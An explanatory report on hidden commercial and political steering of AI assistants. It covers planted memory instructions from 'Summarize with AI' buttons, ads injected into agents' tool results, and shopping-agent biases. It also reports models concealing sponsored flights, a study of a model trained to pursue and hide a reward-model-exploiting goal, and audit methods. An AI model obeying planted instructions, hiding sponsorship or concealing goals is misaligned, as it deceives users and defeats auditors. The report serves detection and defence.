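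The two explanations can both be true. A network that publishes about 10,000 articles a day will sometimes be the only source on a subject that reputable outlets have ignored. Ridl, a site about Russian politics, also treats the two sets of findings as compatible. Alyukov and colleagues accept that people can deliberately create data voids, which are subjects with little reliable coverage, and Guerra and colleagues later showed that a single page can be enough to exploit one. The evidence does count against the idea that volume alone sways answers on well-covered subjects.

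Readers may also not learn where the information came from, just as they may not learn that an article was sponsored. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* found that Wikipedia contributors had cited Pravda sites, and that chatbots drew on the network without disclosing its links to Russia. In the study by Alyukov and colleagues, 30 answers referred to a Pravda site without using it to support the false claim. Only one explicitly identified the site as a source of disinformation, and about a third treated it as one side of "conflicting reports."

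### Instructions planted in an assistant's memory

Many assistants remember things about their users across conversations, which gives outsiders a way to influence later answers. In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were adding "Summarize with AI" buttons to their websites. Clicking one opens the user's assistant with a prefilled request to summarize the page and also to remember the company as a trusted source.

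Microsoft's researchers examined links in email traffic for 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health, finance and law, and one sold security products. The most aggressive requests contained whole passages of marketing copy for the assistant to store in its memory.

A planted memory could help a company more than an optimized page, because it could affect conversations in which the assistant never visits the company's site. Someone who clicked such a button on a finance blog in March might get that blog's view when they ask the assistant about pensions in October. But Microsoft counted only attempts. It doesn't report how many people clicked, how often an assistant stored the instruction, or whether any recommendation changed. It says only that the effect varied between assistants and over time.

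### Shopping agents and the ads aimed at them

A shopping agent compares products and picks one for the user, who may never see the alternatives. Shops and sellers can therefore influence a purchase by changing what the agent reads. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose among eight products in a simulated store. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, tags, prices, ratings and review counts.

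In their statistical model, each feature multiplies a product's odds of selection by e^β. For Claude, an "Overall Pick" tag had a β of 1.06, which multiplied the odds by about 2.89. A product that Claude would otherwise choose 10 percent of the time has odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. The tag raises those odds to 0.321, a probability of 24.3 percent. For Gemini, the same tag raises a 10 percent probability to 42.6 percent. A "Sponsored" tag lowers a 10 percent probability to between 7.9 and 8.9 percent, depending on the AI model.

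Position mattered more than the "Sponsored" tag. Claude chose one product 4.5 percent of the time when it was in the bottom right corner, and about five times as often when it was in the middle of the top row. GPT-4.1 favored the left-hand column, and Gemini favored the two right-hand columns. Telling the agents to ignore position hardly reduced the effect. A store that sells its best positions can therefore sway an agent even though the agent is less likely to choose products tagged "Sponsored".

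Sellers could gain from rewriting their product descriptions too. The researchers had another model revise one product's description without inventing any features. The product's share of purchases rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points with Claude, 5.6 with GPT-4.1 and 4.8 with Gemini. Three-quarters of the revisions had no significant effect, while the most successful one raised a phone case's share by 23.6 points with Gemini. These models are more than a year old, and preferences can change quickly. During the study, an update to Gemini switched its preference from the bottom row to the top.

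Some companies now aim ads at agents. Agents often use outside tools, for example to search a store's catalog, and many connect to these tools through a standard called the Model Context Protocol. The servers that provide the tools can include ads in their results. Unlike ChatGPT's ads, these go into the model's input.

In November, Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026, *Ads for Agents*) reached 101,363 openly accessible server addresses and found evidence of advertising at 579, or 0.57 percent. In tests, 226 of these servers returned ads. The researchers also examined the code of 122,656 tool packages that people install on their own computers and found 52 that serve ads. The true numbers are probably higher, because the researchers couldn't test servers that require a login and could test only some of the tools on the others. The study didn't measure use, so the figures don't show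 how often agents encounter ads.

There are already 173 advertising networks for agents, but the people who run the servers seem to insert most of the ads themselves, usually as affiliate links that earn them a commission. Only 9.3 percent of the 6,499 ads were explicitly labeled as sponsored, and 64.9 percent of the links hid their destination. When a query showed intent to buy, the servers returned different ads but labeled them no better.

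Pouryousef and colleagues measured only what the servers returned, so they did not test whether agents passed these ads on to users. The flight experiments by Wu and colleagues give some reason for concern. The system prompt asked models to favor the sponsors, but the models often didn't mention that a flight was sponsored.

### Defenses and how well they work

Assistants can give poor sources less weight or exclude them. Google now counts attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine as spam. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google* (2026) dates the new wording to 15 May and quotes Google as saying it clarifies that the spam rules cover all of Search. Google can therefore penalize a site for the tactic, but the policy doesn't show how much manipulation Google catches. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing the Pravda network's sites from the model's training data. NewsGuard doubts that blocking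 sites is enough, because the network keeps adding more and the outlets it copies carry the same claims.

An assistant can also compare the pages it retrieves. Martinez describes GRADA, a method that ranks documents using the relationships between them. It reduced the success of some attacks by up to about 80 percent with little loss of accuracy. GRADA would probably help less in a data void, where there may be no honest page to compare with. Martinez also warns that strict filters against promotional writing could penalize small companies that describe their products honestly.

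Citations let users check an answer, but only if the citations are accurate and people read them. In a 2023 audit of four AI search products, the cited pages fully supported only 51.5 percent of the sentences. In a 2026 study that used a different measure, about 11 percent of claims in AI answers were judged insufficiently supported. Germain says people seldom click the links. Even an accurate citation can mislead, because the cited page may itself have been planted. In the data-void experiment, assistants that used the planted page's content nearly always linked to it. A link also doesn't show who paid for the linked page.

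Developers can also have assistants separate instructions from data, as Anthropic wants Claude to do with search results. Microsoft does this in Copilot, and it also filters known attacks and lets users see and delete stored memories. It reports that it could no longer reproduce several earlier problems. But separating instructions from data would not have stopped Germain's article, which needed no hidden instructions. It may also fail against the memory requests, because they arrive in the box where the user types and the assistant may mistake them for the user's own wishes.

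Pouryousef and colleagues propose that ads in tool results carry a separate data field giving the advertiser, the reason for showing the ad and the link's destination. The app could then label the ad regardless of what the model wrote. Server operators would have to fill in the field honestly, but auditors could check their declarations against the affiliate links in the same results.

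## How this compares with manipulated search results and feeds

Website owners were manipulating search results long before anyone wrote pages for AI assistants to read, and critics have worried about the companies that run search engines for almost as long. People disagree about whether that history is a good guide to assistants.

Some people see the steering of AI answers as an old problem with known remedies. In 2013, staff at the US Federal Trade Commission wrote to search companies that users should be able to tell ads from ordinary results whatever form search takes in the future, and their letters mentioned voice assistants. If that principle is enough, regulators can require clear labels, stop companies from favoring their own services and test the answers from outside. In *Ads in Artificial Intelligence*, a technology blogger at Pixel Envy also expects ChatGPT to repeat the history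 of search, but finds this discouraging because Google's search engine, Instagram and YouTube keep growing even though their ads annoy users. Customers may not punish OpenAI for doing the same.

Salvi and colleagues argue that commercial influence in a conversation is different in kind from commercial influence in search results. People using a search engine can scroll past sponsored results, block them with software or learn to recognize them, because each ad is a separate object on the page. In a conversation, there may be no separate ad to block, because the same model answers the question, picks the products and words the descriptions. The user also comes to regard the model as impartial.

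### What Google's founders expected

In 1998, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, then doctoral students at Stanford, described a prototype search engine called Google in *The Anatomy of a Large-Scale Hypertextual Web Search Engine*. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers."

One of their prototype's top results for "cellular phone" was a study of how phones distract drivers. They wrote that a company selling ads to phone makers would have found this result hard to justify to those advertisers. They had also noticed that a major search engine did not return a large airline's homepage to people who typed the airline's name. The airline had bought an expensive ad linked to that name, and a better engine would have made the ad unnecessary.

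Brin and Page thought users would reject open favoritism but tolerate hidden favoritism. A search engine called OpenText had reportedly sold top positions in its results, and it did not survive the uproar. But an engine could add a small bonus to the scores of friendly companies and subtract a little from their competitors' scores, which would be very difficult to detect. Brin and Page wanted at least one competitive search engine to be transparent and run by academics. Google instead became a company that earns most of its revenue from advertising.

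In the best-known case of a search company favoring itself, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for displaying its own price-comparison service prominently in search results while its algorithms demoted rival services. The Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, only on the fourth page. The EU's highest court upheld the fine in September 2024, almost 14 years after the investigation began.

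Investigators in that case could count positions on a page of search results. If an assistant favors its owner's products in its prose, there is no ranking of rivals to check. The motive is also harder to establish, since a model may recommend its maker's products even if nobody asked it to.

### How ad labels faded

The FTC sent letters to seven general search engines, including Google, Bing and Yahoo, and to 17 specialized ones. The letters updated guidance from 2002, under which failing to distinguish ads clearly from search results could count as deception. FTC staff cited a 2012 survey in which nearly half of searchers did not recognize the top ads as ads, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *FTC warns Google, Yahoo, and Bing against 'deceiving' users*. The staff recommended marking ads with more prominent shading, a prominent border, or both.

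Within months, Google began to remove its shading. Search Engine Land's *A visual history of Google ad labeling in search results* traces the changes. For years, Google had shown ads on a colored background, most recently pale yellow. At the end of 2013 it started testing a yellow "Ad" label next to each ad instead, and it released a much smaller version of the label worldwide in 2014. In 2016 the label turned green, the same color as the web addresses in both ads and ordinary results. In 2019 it became plain black text on phones. Google brought that design to desktop computers in January 2020, but partly reversed the change after a backlash.

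A Google executive said in 2016 that the company wanted fewer colors on the page to make the information easier to take in. Edelman (2014) argued in *Google's Advertisement Labeling in 2014* that the loss of color confused users and raised Google's revenue from clicks, with no public benefit that could justify it. This history is consistent with the concern that labels on assistants' ads will become less noticeable in small steps, each with a reasonable explanation.

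Google has since made its ad labels somewhat clearer again, though this took more than a decade. It now groups text ads under a larger "Sponsored results" label that stays on the screen as people scroll, and it has added a button that hides the ads.

Many people can't tell which search results are ads. Lewandowski, Kerkmann and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure*, showed screenshots of Google results to a representative sample of 1,000 German users. Only a small percentage could reliably pick out the ads, and 1.3 percent marked every area correctly. Users who couldn't distinguish ads from results chose ads about twice as often as those who could.

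Marking every area of several screenshots is a demanding test, and people do better on easier ones. According to the *Adults’ Media Use and Attitudes Report 2025* (2025) from Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, 51 percent of people who use search engines could identify sponsored links. The figure was 59 percent among those over 65 and 37 percent among those aged 16 to 24, so growing up with the internet doesn't seem to help. Yet in the following year's survey, reported in Ofcom's *Passive social media use, AI companionship, and online side hustles* (2026), 81 percent were confident that they could recognize advertising.

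### Biased rankings and undecided voters

Unlike ads, which are supposed to be labeled, the order of ordinary search results carries no label. The psychologist Robert Epstein has spent more than a decade testing whether that order can change votes. Epstein and Robertson (2015) reported in *The search engine manipulation effect (SEME) and its possible impact* that biased rankings can shift the preferences of undecided voters by 20 percent or more, and that a company can disguise the bias so that people show no awareness of it. According to *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)*, that research consisted of five experiments with 4,556 participants in the United States and India.

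The American participants chose between two Australian politicians they barely knew, and the Indian participants chose among three candidates in an election about to take place. Participants read short descriptions of the candidates and said whom they would vote for. They then used a mock search engine containing real web pages. Some saw the pages that most favored one candidate first, and others saw the pages that most favored a rival first. In the American experiments, a control group saw pages that alternated between the two candidates. Everyone then said again whom they would vote for.

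Epstein and Robertson's main measure is "vote manipulation power," or VMP, the percentage increase in people who support the candidate their results favored. The computer scientist Katharina Zweig criticizes it. Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, works through the first experiment, in which two groups of 34 people saw biased results. Candidate A's support rose from 8 to 22 in the group whose results favored her, while candidate B's rose from 23 to 24 in the group whose results favored him:

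VMP = (14 + 1) / (8 + 23) = 15/31 ≈ 48 percent

The net gain was 15 people out of 68, or 22 percent, although readers could easily conclude that the rankings had changed half of the participants' minds. Fourteen of the 15 went to candidate A. Zweig objects that the measure adds together the effects of two manipulations, whereas anyone rigging a real election would favor only one side.

Her objection to how Epstein and Robertson describe the result is right, but VMP is useful in a close two-way race. Each person who switches sides takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, which changes the margin by two votes. If each candidate starts with half the voters, VMP equals the change in the margin, which is twice the share of voters who switch.

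This reasoning fails with three candidates, as in the India experiment, which was the most realistic. The number of participants supporting the favored candidates rose from 728 to 805 out of 2,150. That is a VMP of 10.6 percent, but a gain of only 3.6 percent of participants. Zweig puts the effect at between 2 and 4 percent of all voters, depending on the candidate. The 20 percent figure leaves out people who abandoned the favored candidate after searching, on the assumption that a search engine could learn not to show them biased results. A widely quoted figure of 80 percent comes from one of many overlapping subgroups, and with that many, a large number could turn up by chance.

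A shift of 2 to 4 percent would still decide many elections. But these people voted minutes after a single search, with no campaign ads or relatives to sway them the other way.

### Replications and warnings

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the test with the British election of 2015 and participants from 39 countries. Everyone had access to the same 30 pages, and only their order differed. Without any alert, the vote manipulation power (VMP) was 39.0 percent. It fell to 22.1 percent when a banner named the candidate the ranking favored, and to 13.8 percent when a mark beside every result also showed which candidate that page supported. People given these alerts spent more time on lower-ranked results.

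Only alternating the pages for the two candidates eliminated the effect, and this removes the bias from the ranking more than it defends people against it. When there was an alert, noticing the bias helped people resist it. Without an alert, people who noticed the bias shifted further toward the favored candidate than those who didn't, perhaps because they took the higher ranking as a recommendation.

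The effect also extends beyond elections. In *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, Epstein and Li (2024) tested 1,137 Americans without strong opinions on artificial intelligence, fracking or whether people are born gay. The equivalent of VMP was 25.0, 30.9 and 17.8 percent, respectively. In the artificial intelligence experiment, 246 people saw biased results, and the number who supported the favored view rose from 124 to 155, or by 12.6 percentage points.

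Most of this evidence comes from Epstein and his collaborators. Another team ran a behavioral test, reported in *Measuring and Addressing Indexical Bias in Information Retrieval* (2024). A biased order of results also predicted changes in opinion there, but only among people who clicked through to the articles, so headlines alone apparently had little effect.

An assistant's answer already contains the argument, so people don't have to open a search result to read it. *The Answer Bot Effect (ABE)* tested a format between a search page and an assistant, a box with a direct answer above a biased list of results. The vote manipulation power (VMP) was 48.7 percent with the box and 44.1 percent without it, a difference that could be chance. But people with the box opened fewer results, 3.35 on average instead of 4.25.

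### Feeds

Social media feeds influence people more gradually, by deciding what they see every day. When Twitter introduced its algorithmic feed in 2016, it kept a random group of nearly two million accounts on the old chronological one. Ferenc Huszár and colleagues, some of them Twitter employees, used this group to measure how much the algorithm increased the reach of politicians' posts. They reported in 2022 that it amplified the mainstream right more than the mainstream left in six of seven countries. Elon Musk had not yet bought the company, so his politics can't explain the result. The study did not test whether the posts changed anyone's mind.

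Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested that in the summer of 2023, after Musk took over X. They randomly assigned American users to the algorithmic or chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Some of the 4,965 people who finished had to switch from one feed to the other.

Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved several opinions to the right. These users became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime, 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president positively. Their party identification and their hostility towards the other side didn't change. The shift seems to have occurred mainly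 among Republicans and independents.

Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. On the same three questions, people who moved from the algorithmic to the chronological feed differed from those who stayed by at most about 1 point, and none of the differences was significant. In an earlier experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, researchers also switched the algorithm off and found no change in political attitudes.

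Gauthier and colleagues found a likely reason in the accounts people followed. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed more posts by political activists and 58 percent fewer by news organizations. It was about 20 percent more likely to show conservative posts and about 3 percent more likely to show liberal ones. People new to the algorithm began to follow conservative activists. Those who had used it for longer already followed the accounts they liked, and kept seeing them after it was turned off.

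Only about a quarter of participants had chosen to use the chronological feed before the study, so they may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure. The results also don't show that Musk or anyone else wanted the feed to lean right. The algorithm strongly favored posts with many likes and comments, which could have produced the lean unintentionally.

### Point by point

Ofcom's *User experiences of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) Search* defines traditional search by its ranked list of links and AI search by its direct answers in ordinary language. Many of the differences in how the two can be steered follow from this.

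| | Search results | Social media feed | AI assistant | What this means for steering an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternatives shown | A page of links, with more behind it | An endless series of posts | Often one recommendation or a few | Easier, since omissions are hard to see |
| Visibility of sources | Each link shows its website | Each post shows its author | Links in some answers | Easier, since a paid source can look like neutral advice |
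| Control of the wording | Mostly with the websites | Mostly with the people who post | With the model | Much easier |
| Knowledge of the user | Searches and clicks | Follows, likes and viewing habits | What users explain about themselves | Probably easier, especially for shopping |
| Answering objections | No | Other users may reply | Yes, at once | Easier, but users can also question it |
| Outside checking | Repeat the search and compare positions | Collect feeds from volunteers | Repeat the question and interpret varying prose | Harder to catch than in search, but easier than in a feed |
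| Cost of switching | Seconds, though few people do it | Losing contacts and followed accounts | Seconds, plus any stored memories | Harder while good rivals exist |

The biggest difference is control of the wording. A search company can promote a Dell by moving a favorable review to the top, but somebody has to have written that review, and a critical one may be just below it. An assistant can write the favorable review itself, which is probably why sponsored books did so much better with a persuading chatbot than on a search page in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues.

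Having fewer alternatives makes this worse. In the biased-ranking experiments, every page that favored the other candidate was still available, and the alerts led people to look further down the results. Someone who gets a single recommendation from an assistant sees no lower-ranked results unless they ask for them.

Users can ask an assistant to compare five laptops on the same criteria, make the best case against its own recommendation, or argue for the other party's tax plan, none of which a ranked list can do. In the flight experiments, most models stopped promoting the sponsors when asked to disregard them. But a steered model also writes the counterargument, and it may write a weak one. Asking another company's assistant the same question is safer and takes about a minute.

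That option makes switching more important than it was in search. Epstein and Li point out that about 92 percent of searches outside mainland China go through one search engine, so nobody can counter its bias the way a candidate counters a rival's television ad. Assistants now have more competition. Two assistants can still share a slant because their training data is similar, but they are unlikely to have the same sponsor or owner.

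### Which lessons carry over

The history of ad labels applies almost directly to ads displayed around an assistant's answers. A rule that only requires clear labels lets the company decide what is clear, and Google's labels faded soon after the FTC asked for stronger ones. A regulator could instead set the share of users who must recognize an ad in a test, and repeat the test after every redesign. This would do little to limit sponsored persuasion, where people can see the label and still follow the advice.

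Warnings carry over less well from search results to assistants. The most detailed search alerts removed nearly two-thirds of the effect of a biased ranking, while the labels and warning in the book experiment removed about a sixth of the effect measured there. The experiments used different measures, but the alerts were also far more specific, since they named the favored candidate and marked every page. The researchers could do this because independent raters had already scored the pages. An assistant writes its answer only after the user asks, so no one can rate it in advance. Another model could try to rate the sentences as they appear, but its judgment might be slanted too.

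Epstein's percentages don't apply to AI assistants. They measure how the order of search results affects people who know little about the choice, and they depend heavily on the counting method.

In the X experiment, seven weeks of a slanted feed changed people's opinions, so a few months with a slanted assistant might too. Most chatbot experiments last only minutes, so they can't test this. Turning a slant off may also be a poor way to measure its influence. If a company did this for half of an assistant's longtime users and their opinions stayed the same, the slant might have had no effect, or it might have already changed their opinions in a lasting way. To find out which, researchers would have to start with people who had never used the assistant.

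## Can hidden steering be detected from outside?

Someone who could read an assistant's complete instructions and training data would have a fair chance of finding a sponsor's influence. Journalists, academics and most regulators see only the answers, so they have to infer steering from differences between them. But answers also differ by chance, from user to user, and after every update to the model.

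Qiu and Mei's measure of commercial influence requires answers with and without the intervention. Researchers who control the intervention can easily get both, as in the drug-ad experiment that Shryock reported. In a finished product, the company controls the intervention, so an outside tester has to find an approximate comparison.

### What outsiders can compare

To look for hidden steering, a tester can change a name and leave everything else the same. Suppose a question describes two laptops, one called a Dell and the other a Lenovo, and the tester swaps the names in half of the runs. If the assistant picks the Dell in 60 percent of its answers, the laptops' features can't explain this, because each laptop was called a Dell in half of the runs. The same method works for politics if the tester invents a candidate's program and changes only the party. It works less well with real programs,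 since an honest assistant should describe two different tax plans differently.

Swapping names can show that a name affects the answer, but it can't show why. The models that Chu and Hou tested favored a real skincare brand over nine invented ones, with no sign that anyone had paid for this. The method would also miss a company that paid to have sleep supplements come up more often, since that helps every brand of sleep supplement.

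Comparing accounts with and without ads tests the effect of money more directly. But OpenAI shows ads only on its Free and Go plans, so comparing a free account with a Plus account also compares two plans, which may use different models. Testers can avoid this problem by using only free accounts and turning off ads for a random half of them, though this still can't reveal influence that came from training.

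Comparing ChatGPT sessions with and without an ad is not a reliable way to test whether ads change the answers. *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* (Deda, 2026) reports that the same question can bring up an ad in one session and none in another, so a tester could make this comparison. But the ad system reads the conversation, so an answer full of products may attract an ad, and it would then look as if the ad had caused the answer.

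Personalization also makes answers differ. Pouryousef and colleagues describe a 2013 study of Google that ran test accounts alongside an identical control account to separate personalization from noise. It found personalization in 11.7 percent of search results. Someone testing an assistant could likewise begin with pairs of identical new accounts and measure how much the answers differ by chance.

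New test accounts lack the history of someone who has confided in an assistant for a year, and companies may block them. *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok* (2026) reports bans and failed address checks even though its fake users had residential internet addresses and matching time zones. A company that can recognize test accounts could also give them cleaner answers. Volunteers with real accounts would partly solve both problems. For *Software-Supported Audits of Decision-Making Systems* (2021), Matias, Hounsel and Feamster wrote software that generated test ads and coordinated volunteers, who posted 477 of them during the 2018 US election. They found systematic errors in how Facebook and Google enforced their political advertising rules, though the number of volunteers limited the sample.

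A tester can also ask the same questions every week and look for a sudden change in the answers when advertising starts. But models and search tools change all the time. *ChatGPT Changed Their Algorithm 46 Days Before Announcing Ads*, by the marketing agency Seer Interactive, links a rise in citations from December 2025 to the coming ads and calls this finding a "smoking gun." Halliday (2026) reports in *How to Make Brand Content More Visible in AI Search* that citations on brand questions fell 41 percent after the ads began and recovered by March. Ordinary updates could explain both changes. An open model on the tester's own machine is a useful reference because it stays the same from week to week.

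Comparing advertisers with similar companies that don't advertise partly solves this problem. Suppose ChatGPT mentions Dell in 20 percent of laptop answers before Dell starts advertising and in 27 percent afterwards. Over the same period, a similar company without ads rises from 18 to 23 percent. Whatever lifted both companies probably accounts for 5 points of Dell's gain, which leaves 2 points that might come from advertising.

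But companies choose when to advertise. Dell may have bought the ads because it was launching a laptop, and reviews of that laptop would also have raised its mentions. If the assistant recommends only one brand, Dell's gain also lowers its rival's count, so the gap between them exaggerates the effect. There may also be no similar company to compare. Booking.com accounted for 62.57 percent of the travel ads in Deda's data, and it would be hard to find a travel site that differs from it only in advertising.

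Researchers could get around this by buying the ads themselves. They might recruit 40 small companies, choose at random which ones advertise, and compare how often ChatGPT mentions each group. This needn't cost much, since Deda's employer, the marketing software company SE Ranking, got 1,263 clicks in about two weeks, which would come to about $5,000 at $4 each. The experiment would be a good test of whether buying ordinary ads improves a company's place in the answers, though not of private deals with large sponsors.

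### How many answers a test needs

Suppose an assistant normally recommends a brand in 20 percent of its answers, and a sponsor's influence would raise this to 25 percent. The standard formula for the number of answers needed in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives the test 80 percent power, meaning an 80 percent chance of detecting the effect if it exists. For 20 and 25 percent:

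n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,100

| Rise from 20 percent to | Answers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 40 percent | about 80 |
| 25 percent | about 1,100 |
| 22 percent | about 6,500 |
| 21 percent | about 25,600 |

Halving the size of an effect roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect it, so slight steering of many users is hard to detect. If people ask an assistant 10 million questions about laptops a month, a rise of one percentage point in how often it recommends the sponsor's laptops means 100,000 extra recommendations. An outsider would need more than 50,000 answers to detect that rise reliably, ideally collected before the next model update.

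More careful designs need even more answers. The comparison between advertisers and similar companies involves four rates, two before and two after, and would take about 2,100 answers for each rate to detect a 5-point effect. Repeating one question 1,100 times also reveals little about other questions, so a tester should vary the wording and topic and use the same set of questions in each group.

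Testing many brands at once produces false alarms. Deda counted 1,159 advertisers in ChatGPT. If a tester checked every one at the 5 percent level, about 58 would look favored by chance. A threshold strict enough to prevent this would require about 3,400 answers in each group instead of 1,100.

### When the judges disagree

Reading thousands of answers is tedious, so researchers usually have another language model classify them. Maier and colleagues gave the same 1,000 replies from their flight experiment to three such models. GPT-4o classified 47 percent of the replies as recommending the sponsored flight, compared with 65 percent for the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b and 71 percent for GPT-4o mini.

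When a customer had already chosen a flight, the judges agreed well on whether the reply mentioned the sponsored one. They agreed much less on whether the reply concealed the sponsorship. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each found concealment in about a third of the replies, while gpt-oss-120b found it in 5 percent. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was only 0.14 between GPT-4o and gpt-oss-120b on this question.

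Maier and colleagues also ran into three problems while rebuilding the experiment from its published description. Each moved a result by tens of percentage points:

- They let the judge write only 64 tokens. One judge used these up on its own reasoning and returned nothing, so the software recorded every reply as "unclear." The sponsored rate came out at 4.7 percent, when the original results implied about 65.
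- Some models put their answer in a different data field from the one the software read. It stored those replies as blank, which made the models seem to bring up sponsored flights less often.
- The judge could see the model's private reasoning, which contained the words "Sponsoring Partners." It concluded that the model had told the customer about the sponsorship, so concealment came out at 3 percent, compared with about 96 percent in the original.

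None of these choices was a programming error in the usual sense, and someone who made only the last one could have reported that models nearly always disclose their sponsors.

Differences between groups seem more reliable than the rates themselves. When customers asked for a neutral table or made one of the other requests, the average sponsored rate varied by less than 5 points between judges. A tester should therefore use one judge with fixed settings for both groups, avoid telling it which group an answer belongs to, and have people check a sample.

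Even an impartial judge makes small effects harder to detect if it sometimes misclassifies answers. Suppose it correctly flags 90 percent of the answers that recommend the brand and wrongly flags 10 percent of the rest. A true rate of 20 percent then appears as 26 percent (0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × 80), and a true rate of 25 percent appears as 30 percent. The measured difference shrinks from 5 points to 4, and the tester needs about 2,000 answers in each group instead of 1,100.

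*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), an audit of advertising on TikTok, reports that a model correctly identified the type of ad in about 90 percent of 113 hand-checked videos. Accuracy may be lower for assistants, because undisclosed ads on TikTok often contain discount codes or hashtags, while a paid sentence in an assistant's answer may look exactly like an unpaid one.

### Audits since the ads began

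No independent audit appears to have tested whether advertising changes what ChatGPT or Google's AI search writes. In November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues knew of only one audit of ads in any public chatbot. This was *The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, published in August by Emma Lurie, Ro Encarnación, Sorelle Friedler and Danaë Metaxa. Three of them also wrote the Brookings article by Friedler and colleagues.

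An audit reported in Communicate Online's *ChatGPT’s first Ads reveal who is seeing them* examined who sees ads, using 91 accounts created to represent people of different incomes and races. Across more than 127,000 conversations, the accounts received 3,602 ads. The odds of seeing an ad fell by about 2 percent for every $1,000 of additional income, so an account representing someone who earned $50,000 more had little more than a third of the odds (0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36). The audit found no significant effect of race, but its sample was too small to settle that question.

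The ads the researchers collected were clearly separate from ChatGPT's text, as OpenAI promises, but they didn't test whether the text itself had changed. If poorer users see more ads, as their income result suggests, a difference between the answers of people with and without ads could come from income. This is another reason to assign ads at random in such a test. Given the number of conversations in the study, a university team could probably collect enough answers to detect a 5-point effect.

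Deda's much larger collection includes the answers. In July, SE Ranking put 50,006 commercial questions to ChatGPT and got ads on 12,974 of them. The answer cited the advertiser's website in 3.63 percent of these cases and mentioned the brand in 4.44 percent. Deda rightly concludes that paying for an ad rarely gets a company into the answer, but ads could still have some influence. The study doesn't include how often ChatGPT would mention the same brands without the ads. If that rate were 2 percent, advertising would have more than doubled their mentions.

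SE Ranking found a higher figure for Google's AI Mode, which cited 11.53 percent of advertisers. This isn't evidence of steering either, because Google may cite more sources or have better-known advertisers.

The same data raise doubts about OpenAI's promise in February to keep ads out of conversations about health and politics. SE Ranking found ads on 28.69 percent of its healthcare questions and 28.76 percent of its questions about news and politics. OpenAI may not have broken its rule, because all the questions were commercial, many in the second group concerned newspaper subscriptions, and OpenAI had said it would loosen its restrictions over time. Outsiders can check this promise by looking for ads on the screen, so it is much easier to test than answer independence.

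### Evidence from inside

When a company publishes its system prompts, outsiders can compare the assistant's answers before and after a change, as the New York Times did with Grok. But the prompts don't include what a model learned in training, as Grok 4's searches for Musk's opinions showed. A company could also add a sponsor's line for just some users, and a tester would find it only by chance.

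Employees can reveal information that isn't in any prompt. Zoë Hitzig's essay about OpenAI didn't allege that anyone had steered the answers, but she left OpenAI as the ad test began, so the lack of an allegation is little evidence of what the company has done since.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere tested how much inside access helps in detecting a hidden goal. To give a model such a goal, they trained it on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. One supposed quirk was giving recipes higher scores if they contained chocolate. The model learned to exploit these quirks, even when this made its answers worse for the user, and the researchers trained it not to admit doing so.

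Four teams, who were not told the goal, then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Three teams had the model's parameters and training data, and all three found the goal. They searched the data for suspicious passages and used interpretability tools, which show which concepts a model represents as it writes. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as an outside tester would, and did not find the goal.

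One failure by one team is weak evidence that outsiders can't detect hidden steering. A preference for a sponsor may also be easier to find than a preference for chocolate, since testers know to look for brands. But the result suggests that an auditor with the training data can find things that conversation alone would miss. Access to the data might help less where it contains no obvious clue, as with the brand preferences that Parikh traced to post-training.

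### Warning people during the conversation

An ordinary user can't run 1,100 tests before buying a laptop, but software could monitor the conversation and point out manipulation. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), presented in October, describes a chat window that does this. After the assistant's third reply, the window shows a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative and a short tutorial on the display. A tag on each manipulative reply identifies the pressure as emotional, cognitive or social. Users can open a reply to see the phrase highlighted, with an explanation of the tactic and the hidden aim it may serve.

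In one study, 488 Americans asked an assistant for advice on a topic such as managing money. The assistant had secret instructions to push them towards something harmful, such as risky financial decisions. Participants rated a related belief from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The ratings of those with an ordinary chat window moved 15.3 points towards the view the assistant was pushing. The ratings of those who also saw warnings moved 3.3 points, or 78 percent less.

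This reduction is much larger than what labels achieved in the book experiment, or warnings about ChatGPT's politics in the study by DiGiuseppe and Robison. The measures differ, but these warnings may have worked better because they pointed to particular sentences and named the assistant's aim. People also didn't have to confront the assistant to resist it. They challenged its motives in only 4.6 percent of their messages, and in 40.5 percent they didn't push back at all.

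The main weakness is that the interface relied on a plan the assistant wrote before each reply, naming any tactic and hidden aim it would use. A company secretly steering its users would not supply such a plan. Smith and colleagues also tried having a language model find the tactics from the text alone. Two of the researchers labeled 100 replies and agreed only moderately with each other (kappa between 0.35 and 0.49). The model's agreement with them was hardly better than chance (kappa between 0.01 and 0.11), so the team abandoned the attempt.

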